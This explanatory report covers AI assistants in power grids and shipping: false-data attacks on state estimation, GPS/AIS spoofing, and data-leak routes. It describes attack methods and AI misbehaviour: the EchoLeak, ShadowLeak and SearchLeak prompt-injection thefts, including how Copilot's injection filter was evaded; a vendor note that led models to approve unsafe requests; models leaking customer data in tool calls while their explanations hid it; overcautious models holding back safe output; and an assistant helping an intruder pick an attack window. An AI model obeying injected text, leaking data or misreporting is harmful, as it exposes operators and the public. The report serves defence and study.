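Operators cannot put a meter on every wire, and the meters they have are slightly inaccurate. State estimation is a calculation that finds the condition of the network that best fits all the readings together. It starts from the equation

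z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of readings and x is the state of the network, usually the voltages at its connection points, from which the software can compute every power flow. Multiplying x by the matrix H gives the readings that perfect meters would show, and e contains the meters' errors. In a real grid the relation between state and readings is nonlinear, and H is a linear approximation near the current operating point.

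The software chooses the estimate x̂ that makes the weighted sum of squared differences between z and Hx as small as possible, with more weight on accurate meters than on poor ones. Engineers call this weighted least squares. If W is the matrix of weights, the solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz.

The remaining differences, r = z − Hx̂, are the residuals. When a meter breaks, its reading usually stops fitting the others and the residuals grow. Operators therefore compare the weighted sum of squared residuals with a threshold, and often compare the largest single residual with a second threshold.

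An attacker who alters several readings in a coordinated way can pass this residual test. Call the alteration a, so that the software receives z + a. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the readings have changed exactly as they would if the state had really moved by c. The formula then gives x̂ + c, and the residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before the attack. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, credits the result to a 2009 paper by Liu, Ning and Reiter.

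A single power line shows the effect. Suppose the line is rated for 0.8 but actually carries 0.9, in units of 100 megawatts, so it is overloaded. A meter at each end counts power entering the line as positive. Ignoring losses, the meters read 0.9 and −0.9. The state is the flow, a single number, and H is the column (1, −1). If both meters are equally accurate, the estimate is half the difference between the readings, x̂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2.

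| Readings received | Estimated flow | Residuals | Apparent condition of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and −0.9 (true) | 0.9 | 0 and 0 | Overloaded by 0.1 |
| 0.7 and −0.7 (both altered) | 0.7 | 0 and 0 | Spare capacity of 0.1 |
| 0.7 and −0.9 (first altered) | 0.8 | −0.1 and −0.1 | Exactly at its rating |

Altering both readings is an attack of the form a = Hc with c = −0.2. The residuals stay at zero, and the line appears to have 10 megawatts of spare capacity when it is overloaded by 10 megawatts. Altering only the first reading leaves two residuals of magnitude 0.1. If the meters have a standard error of 0.01, the weighted sum of squared residuals is 200, so a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, whose threshold is about 6.6, easily detects the attack.

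An assistant that looks up the estimate after the coordinated attack will correctly read 0.7, correctly compare it with the line's rating, and tell the engineer that the line can take more power.

Such an attacker must know the network model well enough to work out H and must control every reading that would otherwise disagree. That is difficult where many meters overlap. Local distribution networks have far fewer meters, and the software fills the gaps with load forecasts. If the line in the example had only one meter, the estimate would always equal its reading and the residual would be zero, so the attacker would have to change only one number. The readings from solar installations in Xia's simulated network come close to this. Typically only about 1 per cent of a change in an installation's reported active power shows up in that reading's own residual.

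### An action check that relied on the same false data

Researchers who let language models propose grid operations often add a check that simulates each proposal before anyone carries it out. The simulation starts from an estimate of the grid's state, calculated from measurements. If false data have shifted that estimate, the assistant and the check both use the same wrong starting point, so passing the check is not evidence that the action is safe.

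Xia tested this on a computer model of a feeder, a local distribution line with its branches. The model is a standard test network with 123 connection points (buses), to which Xia added 26 solar installations with a combined capacity of 8.13 megawatts. Solar power raises the local voltage, so the operator caps how much the installations may export. Each case includes requests to raise the caps on two to five installations. A request is unsafe if granting it would push the voltage anywhere on the feeder above 105 per cent of its nominal value.

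The simulation kept a "true" grid separate from the operator's model of it, which Xia built from records and measurements. Xia could therefore see what an approved request would have done to the "true" grid. The study covers 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the voltage limit.

The simulated attacker controls the data that the solar installations send through their manufacturers' cloud services, but not the utility's own SCADA measurements or its customers' smart meters. Such access is plausible because a 2025 report by the security company Forescout, which Xia cites, disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in three large manufacturers' cloud platforms and inverters, the devices that convert solar panels' output for the grid. The attacker also knows the operator's model and picks alterations that barely affect the result of the residual test. The largest change to any reported voltage was typically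 about half a per cent.

The ordinary action check would have rejected 99 per cent of the unsafe requests in this set without the attack, but it approved 95 per cent of them under attack. Asking the solar installations for their readings again barely helped, because the attacker supplied the same false values a second time. A stricter voltage margin of 1 per cent cut unsafe approvals to 22 per cent, but it also rejected every safe request.

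Xia's alternative check takes readings from up to four smart meters where the proposed change would raise the voltage most. It adds the predicted rise to each reading and refuses the request if any total exceeds the limit. It then tries part of the change and compares the real response with the prediction. This check approved 3.1 per cent of the unsafe requests. It also rejected 22 per cent of the safe ones, but all of those lay within 1 per cent of the limit. A version without the trial step rejected 56 per cent of safe requests in the quarter-point nearest the limit, falling to 1 per cent in the furthest quarter-point. Most requests in everyday operation are nowhere near the limit, so the check should reject a much smaller share of safe requests there.

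The check's performance also depended on how it used the independent readings. Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimator as additional measurements, then adjusted this method and the direct comparison to reject similar numbers of safe requests. The estimator-based check approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, against 8 per cent for the direct comparison. Least squares fits all its inputs together, so the four independent readings moved the estimate only about a sixth of the way back towards the true values. Giving all the solar data much less weight closed most of the gap, but an operator would have to know beforehand which data to distrust.

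Attackers got more unsafe requests past a check when they tailored the false data to it, but the check that used independent meters still worked better than the others.

This single-author preprint simulates steady conditions on one feeder, without delays in the meter readings. The exact percentages depend on choices such as how close the requests were to the limit. The basic finding, that a check using only the altered data can't distinguish the false state from a real one, follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on those details.

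### Claude models with access to independent meters

Xia then had the language models Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 decide on the requests. The models could run the state estimator, simulate an action, read up to 12 smart meters and try out part of a change. They could then approve the request in full or in part, reject it or pass it to a person. Xia expected them to fail as the ordinary action check had, because their tools relied on the same estimate.

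Across 174 unsafe requests under false data, with no misleading note and no checking procedure in the prompt, none of the models' decisions caused a violation. A simple script that relied on the estimate caused one every time. The models usually read the smart meters without being told to, found that voltages near the solar installations were higher than the estimate, and reduced or refused the request. With 174 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent.

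The result depended on the models having access to smart meters and to labels showing where each piece of data came from. An assistant connected only to the state estimate would have had nothing to compare it with. The models were also cautious when nothing was wrong, allowing only 68 to 76 per cent of the additional solar output that would have been safe.

In another set of runs, the request came with a short note from the company that manages the installations, stating that verification was not required. The note worked much like an instruction hidden in a document and made the models less likely to check. They now approved three of 87 unsafe requests. Opus approved none, Haiku approved two without reading any meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the requesting installations and none where the simulation predicted the largest rise.

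When Xia wrote the checking procedure into the prompt, no model fully approved an unsafe request under false data, even with the note. Opus partly approved one request, which ended 0.04 per cent above the limit. Applying the independent check to the models' decisions from outside removed all three violations the note had caused.

Three failures are too few to rank the models, and they all come from one company. The attackers also did not adapt to the models' behavior, for example by falsifying only points that the models rarely checked.

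### Wrong records without an attacker

The state estimator needs meter readings and a description of how the network is connected. The description comes from records, which are often out of date. In the example of the overloaded line, a database that gives the rating as 1.0 would make a flow of 0.9 look safe even if the meters were perfectly accurate. Xia mentions that TwinGridShield, an earlier action check, accepted 30 per cent of unsafe actions when the recorded line ratings were 20 per cent too high.

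Xia introduced six kinds of ordinary error into the feeder's records and settings. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that passed each check.

| Error | Check using shared data | Check using independent meters and a trial step |
|---|---|---|
| Solar installation recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Wrong electrical impedance for a side branch | 24% | 10% |
| Voltage regulator one step away from its reported position | 14% | 1% |
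| Inverter's voltage control off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| Capacitor bank recorded as off when on | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong switch positions | 0% | 0% |

The last two errors were large enough to fail the residual test, but this also stopped normal work. With wrong switch positions, the shared-data check rejected every safe request and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the records.

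Wrong phase labels were the hardest to deal with. A feeder carries power on three conductors, or phases, and a house or solar installation may be connected to just one. If the records list the wrong phase, the simulation predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. The smart meters' labels come from the same records, so the check may also read the wrong meters, even though their readings are independent of the attacker's data.

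The Claude models also caused violations. Without a checking procedure in the prompt, Haiku caused four in 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet one and Opus none. With the procedure, the counts were one, four and two, a difference that could easily be chance. In a further trial, Xia offered Haiku and Sonnet the independent check as a tool. Haiku used it in 93 per cent of cases and Sonnet in all. Making its use compulsory did not reduce violations, since nearly all the remaining ones came from wrong phase labels that the check had missed.

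An operator looking at a mislabelled phase can't tell whether an intruder changed the label or a technician made a mistake. The error affects the assistant's answer in the same way in either case, so correcting records is a security measure as well as ordinary maintenance.

### False positions at sea

Ships face a similar problem because most get their position from satellites, such as those of the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose signals are faint by the time they reach the sea. Jamming drowns the signals in radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver shows a false position while seeming to work normally. The two are often used together. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, the head of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation explains that once jamming makes a receiver lose the real satellites, the receiver searches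 for anything resembling them and locks on to a stronger counterfeit.

A ship's navigation system passes a false position on to the AIS transponder, which broadcasts it. Kassas's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* describes how the position then reaches nearby vessels, shore authorities, insurers and commercial tracking services. Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026) points out that AIS has no built-in way to verify it.

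A crew can also falsify its AIS messages while its own satellite receiver works correctly. Smugglers and illegal fishing fleets do this to avoid attention. In September 2026, MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report* described a Chinese research vessel that had been in the Bashi Channel, north of the Philippines, for several days while its AIS messages gave a position elsewhere. The source is Windward, an Israeli company that sells ship-tracking intelligence.

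*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) measured how widespread outside interference is, using AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The researchers' software flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots, and positions more than 5 kilometres from where a ship's previous movement predicted. It then looked for places where many ships showed such errors at once, because a broken transponder or a dishonest crew affects only one vessel. The study found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing, including the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean and the Strait of Hormuz.

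The 5-kilometre threshold avoids many false alarms but makes the method miss smaller displacements. An error of a few hundred metres can put a ship on a shoal.

GPS interference increased sharply when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites Windward's count of more than 1,100 ships affected that day. Some appeared to be at airports, and others at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 vessels up to 3 March, while Starboard told The Insider that at least 1,000 had been affected (*At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*). The companies evidently count in different ways, so their figures are a better guide to the scale of the interference than to the exact number of ships.

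The problem has continued. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* cites Windward's worldwide figures for the third quarter of 2026: 5,131 jamming incidents a day and 124,235 vessels affected.

False positions can occur without an attack. On 29 January 2026, the reported positions of at least seven ships near Los Angeles and Long Beach jumped suddenly, and one large container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) says that local authorities identified a GPS testing event as the likely cause. All the ships reached port safely.

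### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. The grounding has become the standard example of physical damage from spoofing, and people often describe it with more certainty than the public evidence supports. Cichocki's *Artificial Intelligence in Maritime Cybersecurity* gives the wrong year, 2023.

Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that the ship was sailing from Sudan to Jeddah when it left its intended course and grounded near the Eliza Shoals. Its AIS track contained large jumps. One put the ship about 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Raymaker and colleagues had found the same pattern of interference at the same place in data from January 2025, four months before the grounding.

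The tracking company Pole Star concluded within days that false GPS signals had misled the crew of the MSC Antonia. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) presents this as confirmation, but it is one company's analysis. BIMCO, a large association of shipowners, is more cautious, saying that the ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. No official investigation report is known to have confirmed the cause.

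Spoofing is the most likely explanation. The AIS jumps are good evidence that something disturbed the satellite receiver, but they can't show whether the crew steered by the false position, or why other instruments failed to warn them in time. A crew would probably notice a position 80 kilometres inland, so the dangerous error may have been a smaller, more plausible one.

### How an assistant would inherit the error

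Suppose an analyst at a shipping company asks an assistant how many vessels passed through the Strait of Hormuz in August 2026. The assistant queries an AIS database, finds 642 recorded transits and answers "642". According to Windward's analysis, as reported in PortNews' *Windward flags 1.24m false ship-to-ship meetings in bunker compliance warning*, jamming had corrupted the position data, and 393 of those transits never happened. The assistant would have counted the records correctly, but its answer would be more than twice the real number of transits in them, which was 249.

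Missing data can also cause an assistant to undercount vessels. Fortune reports that on 21 April Windward identified 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, of which only 74 were transmitting AIS. An assistant that relied on AIS alone would have reported a quarter of the vessels Windward identified.

Companies that refuel or insure ships search AIS histories for meetings at sea, because tankers under sanctions transfer oil that way. Windward counted 1.24 million false meetings in the second quarter of 2026. If an assistant writes that two tankers "met for three hours", it sounds like an observation, but the assistant has only two sets of reported coordinates. Someone reading the summary also doesn't see the jagged track on a map that might have raised suspicion.

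Reasonable design choices in some research systems could make this worse. In *Context-Enriched Natural Language Descriptions of Vessel Trajectories*, language models wrote accounts of 460 voyages in Danish waters. The models were told to use only the supplied data, which is a sensible way to stop them inventing things. They were also told that a gap in communication can make a ship suddenly appear far from its previous position, so they could mistake a jump caused by spoofing for an innocent gap. Another language model then scored the accounts for accuracy against the same data, so an account that matched falsified data could get full marks.

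*AIS-LLM*, which writes traffic briefings, has a related weakness. Its developers removed all messages with speeds above 30 knots before training and testing. This filter removes ordinary errors, but it would also remove the 100-knot jump seen off California, which would warn a person that something was wrong. It would not remove a smooth false track at 12 knots.

### Evidence that does not depend on the satellites

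A second tracking website offers little protection against a false position, since it probably received the same AIS broadcast. The ship's electronic chart may take its position from the same satellite receiver. A neighbouring ship's position is also poor confirmation, because a spoofing transmitter usually affects all ships in the area. Comparing these sources therefore adds little evidence, much like taking a second reading from Xia's compromised solar installations.

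Instruments that work differently provide better evidence. On 1 October 2026, the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency told mariners to practise with radar, visual and celestial navigation, and dead reckoning, which calculates a position from course, speed and time. PortNews reported the advice alongside Windward's figures. The table shows how some of this evidence could expose a false position.

| Evidence | What could reveal the error | Main limitation |
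|---|---|---|
| Radar | The coastline is at the wrong distance, or a ship on AIS produces no echo | Needs land or another object within range |
| Visual bearings | A lighthouse is not in the direction that the reported position implies | Needs visible landmarks |
| Water depth | The echo sounder shows 15 metres where the chart shows 200 | Many places have the same depth |
| Compass heading and speed through the water | The reported track runs north while the ship is heading west | Currents cause errors that grow with time |
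| Satellite images | A ship is missing from its reported position, or present without AIS | Images may arrive too late for navigation |

Some of these comparisons already work from shore. During the interference in the Gulf in 2026, ships on the tracking service MarineTraffic appeared to be moving in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. gCaptain reports that the service recognised the movements as false partly because the tracks did not match the headings the ships were reporting. A ship's heading normally comes from its compass, so spoofing the satellite receiver does not change it. Comparing track and heading would not expose a crew that falsifies the whole AIS message, including the heading.

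Engineers are also developing receivers that use other radio signals. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* describes a test in which researchers navigated a land vehicle for nearly 5 kilometres without GPS, using signals from mobile-phone masts, with an error of about 2 metres. But an expert quoted in the article warns that insurers may refuse to pay after a collision if the crew relied on equipment the insurers had not approved.

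An assistant could make several of these comparisons itself, but it would need read access to more of the ship's systems. When asked whether the ship is on course, it could check the reported position against the charted depth, the echo sounder and the radar, and report any disagreement. Someone would have to decide which source takes priority when they conflict.

There is no known published test of a language model summarising spoofed AIS data, with or without other evidence such as a radar or depth reading. A current model may well notice a tanker at an airport or a container ship doing 100 knots, but there is less reason to expect it to notice a false track that stays at sea and moves at a normal speed. Xia's trials give some reason to think that models would use radar or depth readings if they had them, but those trials concerned voltages on a simulated feeder.

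## Disclosure of operational data

An assistant that can compare more data sources is harder to deceive, but it can also disclose more. An analyst who can ask about a ship's radar, echo sounder and voyage plan in one place can learn a great deal in a few minutes, and so can an intruder who has taken over the analyst's account. A data leak does not disrupt the pumps or engines, so the company may notice nothing until someone uses the information.

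### Which data matter, and to whom

CISA classifies network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic as engineering configuration data. It distinguishes these from ephemeral data, which are the measurements a system produces, such as voltages, temperatures and flow rates.

Configuration data are valuable to attackers because plants change slowly. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, guidance led by Australia's national cyber security centre, gives the example of an attacker who knows that address 1250 in a control system is a circuit breaker. The attacker can write malware for that breaker and test it beforehand. Such details are unlikely to change within five years and may stay the same for 20 or more. Renumbering the devices in a working substation would be a major engineering project, so a company could not replace leaked addresses in minutes as it can a stolen password.

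Attackers often don't need to enter the control network to get operational data. ASD's ACSC lists places where copies may collect, including email, laptops, backups, cloud storage, and the files of vendors and consultants. In December 2025, an attacker who tried to destroy data at Polish energy sites also used stolen passwords to download material from Microsoft 365 accounts. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the attacker was particularly interested in files and emails about SCADA systems, the modernisation of OT networks and technical work. The report mentions no assistant in this theft. But office assistants search email, Teams chats and SharePoint documents, so a thief with the same passwords could ask one for the SCADA files.

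Measurements collected over time show what a plant or its customers are doing. A factory's power consumption, for instance, shows when its shifts run. CISA warns that training a model on measurements can also preserve them for longer than usual, because the model may store them in statistical form. An outsider would probably struggle to recover a single pressure reading from such a model, which is more likely to reproduce a naming convention that appears in hundreds of documents.

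Shipping companies hold equivalents of both classes. The time spans in the table are rough estimates.

| Data | Who could use them | How long they stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| Routes and positions | Pirates, armed groups, competitors | Days or weeks |
| Cargo documents | Thieves, smugglers, competitors | Until delivery |
| Fuel and engine performance | Competitors, charterers in a dispute | Months or years |
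| Crew records | Fraudsters, blackmailers | Years |
| Ship security plan | Pirates, smugglers | Until the next revision |
| Network drawings, control logic | Attackers targeting the ship's equipment | Often the life of the ship |

A ship's security plan is especially sensitive. It covers restricted areas, responses to threats and, according to shipinspection.eu, the places where the crew can trigger the ship's security alert. Under the international code reproduced in EduMaritime's *IMO ISPS Code Section 9*, even government inspectors may not normally read the plan.

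Ships' position data can interest armed groups. Imperial Kitten, an Iran-linked hacking group, broke into a ship's AIS platform in December 2021 and later watched another vessel through its onboard cameras, according to SecurityWeek. Amazon found that the group searched for the AIS position of a particular ship on 27 January 2024. Five days later, US Central Command reported an ineffective Houthi missile strike on the same ship. Amazon calls the correlation between the search and the strike "unmistakable", but the timing alone can't show that the Houthis used what the hackers found.

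### Six routes out of the company

The table lists the main ways an assistant can disclose data. An operator can block some of them with ordinary access controls, but preventing others depends on the provider or on how the model behaves.

| Route | What enters | What leaves | Where the operator can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage or training by the model provider | Questions, documents, tool results | Copies on the provider's computers, perhaps traces in a later model | Before sending, or by contract |
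| Legal access by a foreign government | Data held by a provider under foreign law | Whatever the provider has kept | Choice of provider, short retention |
| Retrieval that ignores permissions | A question from someone with limited access | Documents or values closed to that person | In the search or database |
| Tool-call arguments | A legitimate task, plus data already in the context | Unneeded values in a request to an outside service | Before the software executes the call |
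| Injected instruction | Text written by an outsider | Data inside a link, image address or message | At outgoing connections |
| Logs and assistant memory | Earlier conversations | Old data, to administrators, contractors or later users | Retention limits, access rules |

One-way transfer closes none of these routes, because disclosure involves data travelling outwards, which is the direction that the transfer allows.

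### What the provider receives and keeps

If the model runs in its provider's data centre, the provider receives the whole context with every request. In the pump example, the context included the engineer's question and three rows from the historian. Encrypting the connection prevents eavesdropping, but the provider's computers normally have to decrypt the text to compute an answer.

The contract largely determines what happens to text after an operator sends it to the assistant. CISA advises operators to agree with their vendors on a data-usage policy that covers training, storage, encryption and the country where the data are kept. Such a policy gives the operator grounds for a complaint, but the operator usually cannot check whether the provider deleted a particular file.

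A contract with a provider can't override the law. CISA warns that businesses based abroad may have to follow their governments' directions, even against a customer's interests. The risk depends on where the provider is based as well as where its servers are, so using a data centre in the operator's own country doesn't remove it. A ship's flag state, owner, satellite company and model provider may all be in different countries. The strongest protection is to keep sensitive data away from externally hosted models, as CISA recommends, so that the provider has none to hand over.

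Employees can disclose plant data without telling anyone by pasting it into a public chatbot. In *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Labs cites a 2025 IBM study in which 20 per cent of respondents reported a data breach linked to AI tools that their company had not approved. The study is not specific to industrial plants. Scott Reynolds, a former president of the International Society of Automation, says in the article that this shouldn't be a problem on a well-run OT network because it has no direct internet connection. That is a fair point about the control room, but many of the diagrams and equipment lists are on office computers with internet access.

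### Retrieval with the wrong permissions

The MCP server in the pump example logs in to the historian with its own credentials. If that account can read everything, a contractor who is only allowed to see pump 2 can ask about pump 3 and get an answer, because the historian cannot identify who asked.

The remedy is to run each query with the user's own permissions, so that the historian itself blocks requests for data the user isn't allowed to see. Document search takes more work because the software usually builds an index, a searchable copy of the text, in advance. Someone has to copy each document's access list to the index and keep it up to date. Otherwise the assistant may keep quoting a network diagram after the company has restricted access to it.

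If a model's context includes operational data that the model has been told not to reveal, their protection depends on the model following that instruction.

### Data copied into tool calls

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested how well models follow such instructions when they write tool calls. The model could see an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. It had to draft a neutral product offer as a tool call, which required none of these details.

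The researchers varied the pressure on the model to include the details and the strictness of the privacy policy. The lowest of the six pressure levels had no memo, only empty fields for the details. At the other five, a memo ranged from a request for age information to a claim that a compliance manager had overruled the privacy rules. The policy had four levels, from no visible rule to an explicit ban that took precedence over any memo. Each of five models received all 24 combinations once, for a total of 120 sessions. A session counted as a disclosure if at least one of the four details appeared in the tool call's arguments.

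| Model | Disclosures in 24 sessions | Disclosures in 6 sessions under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 (75.0%) | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15 (62.5%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 (45.8%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 (45.8%) | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 (20.8%) | 1 |

Half the sessions ended in a disclosure, and the tool calls that disclosed data contained an average of 3.25 of the four details. Stricter wording reduced the overall disclosure rate from 66.7 per cent with no visible rule to 26.7 per cent under the strictest policy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed data in four of six sessions in each of those two conditions.

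Reading the model's explanations would not have revealed the problem reliably. The two DeepSeek models disclosed data in 26 sessions, and the wording of their responses never showed that they were making an exception to the policy. An operator therefore has to inspect the arguments of each call. Dong and colleagues built a program that does this before the call is sent, but so far they have only confirmed that it works on a few replayed examples.

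The study is too small to rank the models. Haiku's low rate is partly an artefact, because the software could extract arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses and the other 10 could not count as disclosures. The researchers captured the tool calls on their own computer, so no data reached an outside service. They also tested only one task, in marketing, and a model may treat a customer's income differently from a breaker's address.

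An assistant could easily disclose operational data while ordering a part for a plant. Suppose an engineer asks it to order a seal for pump 2 through a supplier's online service. The supplier states in its instructions that warranty checks require the pump's network address and the name of its controller. The assistant has both in its context from an earlier question and enters them in the order form's "additional information" field. The seal arrives on time, but the supplier now holds configuration data it did not need. The engineer would see this only if the chat program displayed the full request.

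### EchoLeak and later flaws in office assistants

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, by sending an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked.

The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request so that Microsoft's injection filter doesn't flag it. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about internal documents, and Copilot retrieves the email along with them. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes the most sensitive details from the context. When the employee's program automatically tries to load the image, it sends the details out.

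Two further safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed ordinary external links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The program also loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, including the attacker's. The employee didn't have to click anything, and the email told Copilot not to mention it.

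TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* points out that Copilot is designed to respect each user's permissions. That didn't prevent the theft, because the employee was entitled to read the stolen documents. The outsider who wrote the email was not, but Copilot processed the email using the employee's access.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not need to act, and Microsoft knew of no attack on any of them. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. The changes reportedly also let companies stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the American vulnerability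 database gave it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first case of prompt injection used to steal data from an assistant in commercial service. However, it was a demonstration by researchers, and Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Unlike those attacks, it didn't require the victim to click.

Similar flaws have appeared since. In ShadowLeak, reported to OpenAI in June 2025 and fixed in early August, a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's web address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have seen it. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, June 2026) described another chain of flaws in Copilot, which could expose emails, meeting details, login codes and files if a user clicked one link.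 The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so, as The Next Web notes, the usual filters for suspicious links were unlikely to stop it.

There is no publicly known case of an assistant disclosing an energy or shipping operator's data. The theft in Poland relied on stolen passwords, and researchers found EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and SearchLeak in general office products. The lack of cases is mildly reassuring at best, because few operators have connected assistants to sensitive data for long, and a leak like ShadowLeak might leave no trace in the victim's own records.

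### Copies in logs and memory

Companies need logs of an assistant's tool calls to find out what it disclosed, but a complete log also contains the disclosed data. If an engineer asks for a substation's control logic, the answer may remain in the chat history, in the MCP server's log and in a monitoring service run by another company. Restricting access to the original file does not restrict access to these copies. ASD's ACSC tells operators to find out where their OT log files are stored and analysed, and the same advice applies to an assistant's logs.

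An assistant with memory might store a breaker's address during a repair job and include it weeks later in a letter to a supplier. If several employees share the memory, the assistant can answer one person's question with information that only another was allowed to see. The simplest precautions are to keep configuration data out of memory and give each user a separate store.

### Harmless answers that add up

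An assistant can disclose sensitive information through answers that aren't secret on their own. Suppose an intruder has taken over a maintenance planner's account at a grid company and wants to know when an attack on one substation would do the most harm. The substation has two transformers, and either can carry the local load alone. Over a few days, the intruder asks the assistant three ordinary questions.

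| Question | Answer | Hours of the year that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| When is transformer 1 due for maintenance? | Out of service from Monday 11 to Friday 15 January | 120 |
| How much load could the neighbouring substations take over? | 20 megawatts, which local demand exceeds from 4 to 8 pm that week | 20 |
| Who is on call that week? | A local technician, except on Thursday evening, when the nearest is two hours away | 4 |

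The planner's colleagues might well mention any of these facts in an email. Together they single out four hours of the year. If transformer 2 fails between 4 and 8 pm on Thursday 14 January, the neighbouring substations can't supply everyone, and no technician will arrive for two hours.

On a ship, the three answers might be that one of two generators is under repair until Friday, that the ship will pass through a narrow strait on Wednesday night, and that an engineer is leaving at the last port before the strait. The intruder then knows that losing the other generator on Wednesday night would leave the ship without main power in confined waters, with a short-handed engine room.

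Permission checks don't catch this, because the planner is allowed to see every answer. CISA warns more generally that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan a more targeted attack. Without an assistant, attackers would have to find out which systems hold the answers and learn to query each one. The assistant saves them that work and can also, if asked, work out when the substation is most exposed.

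A company can't simply block that last question, because planners also ask it when they want to avoid scheduling maintenance in a bad week. But it can limit the data that any one assistant combines, for example by keeping staff rotas out of an assistant that reads network data. The planner then has to look up the rota separately, which takes a minute for the planner but is harder for an intruder.

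### Provider-hosted and local models

Operators can avoid sending data to a model provider by running a model on their own computers in the plant, in the office or on board. CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can work on site or without a constant internet connection, and some suppliers are preparing for this. In Labs's article, a manager at Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions, which makes SCADA software, expects on-site assistants with a fully contained language model. A model on board a ship also keeps working when the satellite link fails.

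With a local model, the provider has no copy of the data to train on or to hand over to a foreign government, unless the vendor keeps remote access for support. A ShadowLeak-style request would also have to leave through the operator's own network, where a firewall could block or at least record it. With a provider-hosted agent that browses the web, only the provider can block or record such a request.

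Local hosting does little to prevent disclosure by other routes. A local assistant can still retrieve documents that its user is not allowed to see, include too much information in an order to a supplier, or help an intruder find the four worst hours of the year. If the operator trains the model on its own records, anyone who copies the model file may also obtain some of those records. The operator also has to defend the server that holds the model's document index, which becomes an attractive target.

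Local hosting can increase the risk, since it usually means using an open model, and several open models resist hidden instructions poorly. Operators also have to install security fixes themselves, whereas Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability for all its customers at once. A small shipping company may well be worse at keeping its systems patched than a large provider.

Local hosting therefore makes most sense for data that an operator can't risk storing on someone else's computers, such as control logic and ship security plans. But ASD's ACSC recommends keeping critical OT data in a protected store, separate from the office network and the internet. An assistant on the office network would then have no access to that data, whether or not its model ran locally.

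## How a wrong answer can become a physical accident

Stolen drawings and wrong answers do no physical damage until someone or something acts on them. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant for the minimum speed of the pump that feeds water to a boiler, and the assistant gives a figure that is too low. For the pump to change speed, the engineer has to believe the figure and enter it, or, if the assistant has write access, software has to accept its tool call. The pump then slows and the water level in the boiler falls. A separate level switch should cut off the fuel before the boiler runs dry. An accident happens only if the engineer or the software accepts the wrong figure and the switch also fails.

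Several barriers give much better protection than one, provided that they fail independently. Take some invented numbers. One answer in 100 is dangerously wrong, the engineer misses one such error in 10, and the level switch fails one time in 100. The chance that any given answer leads to an accident is then

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. At 100 such answers a day, the plant would have an accident about every 1,000 days. But if the engineer checks each answer in the same outdated manual that the assistant used, the check catches nothing, and the plant would have an accident about every 100 days.

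### What protective systems do

Plants and ships have protective equipment that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens the circuit breakers when the values indicate a fault. An interlock blocks a command in the wrong circumstances, such as a command to start a pump while its inlet valve is closed. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and shuts a process down when a pressure, temperature or level passes a fixed limit. Crews can usually also take manual control, for example from a panel next to the ship's engine.

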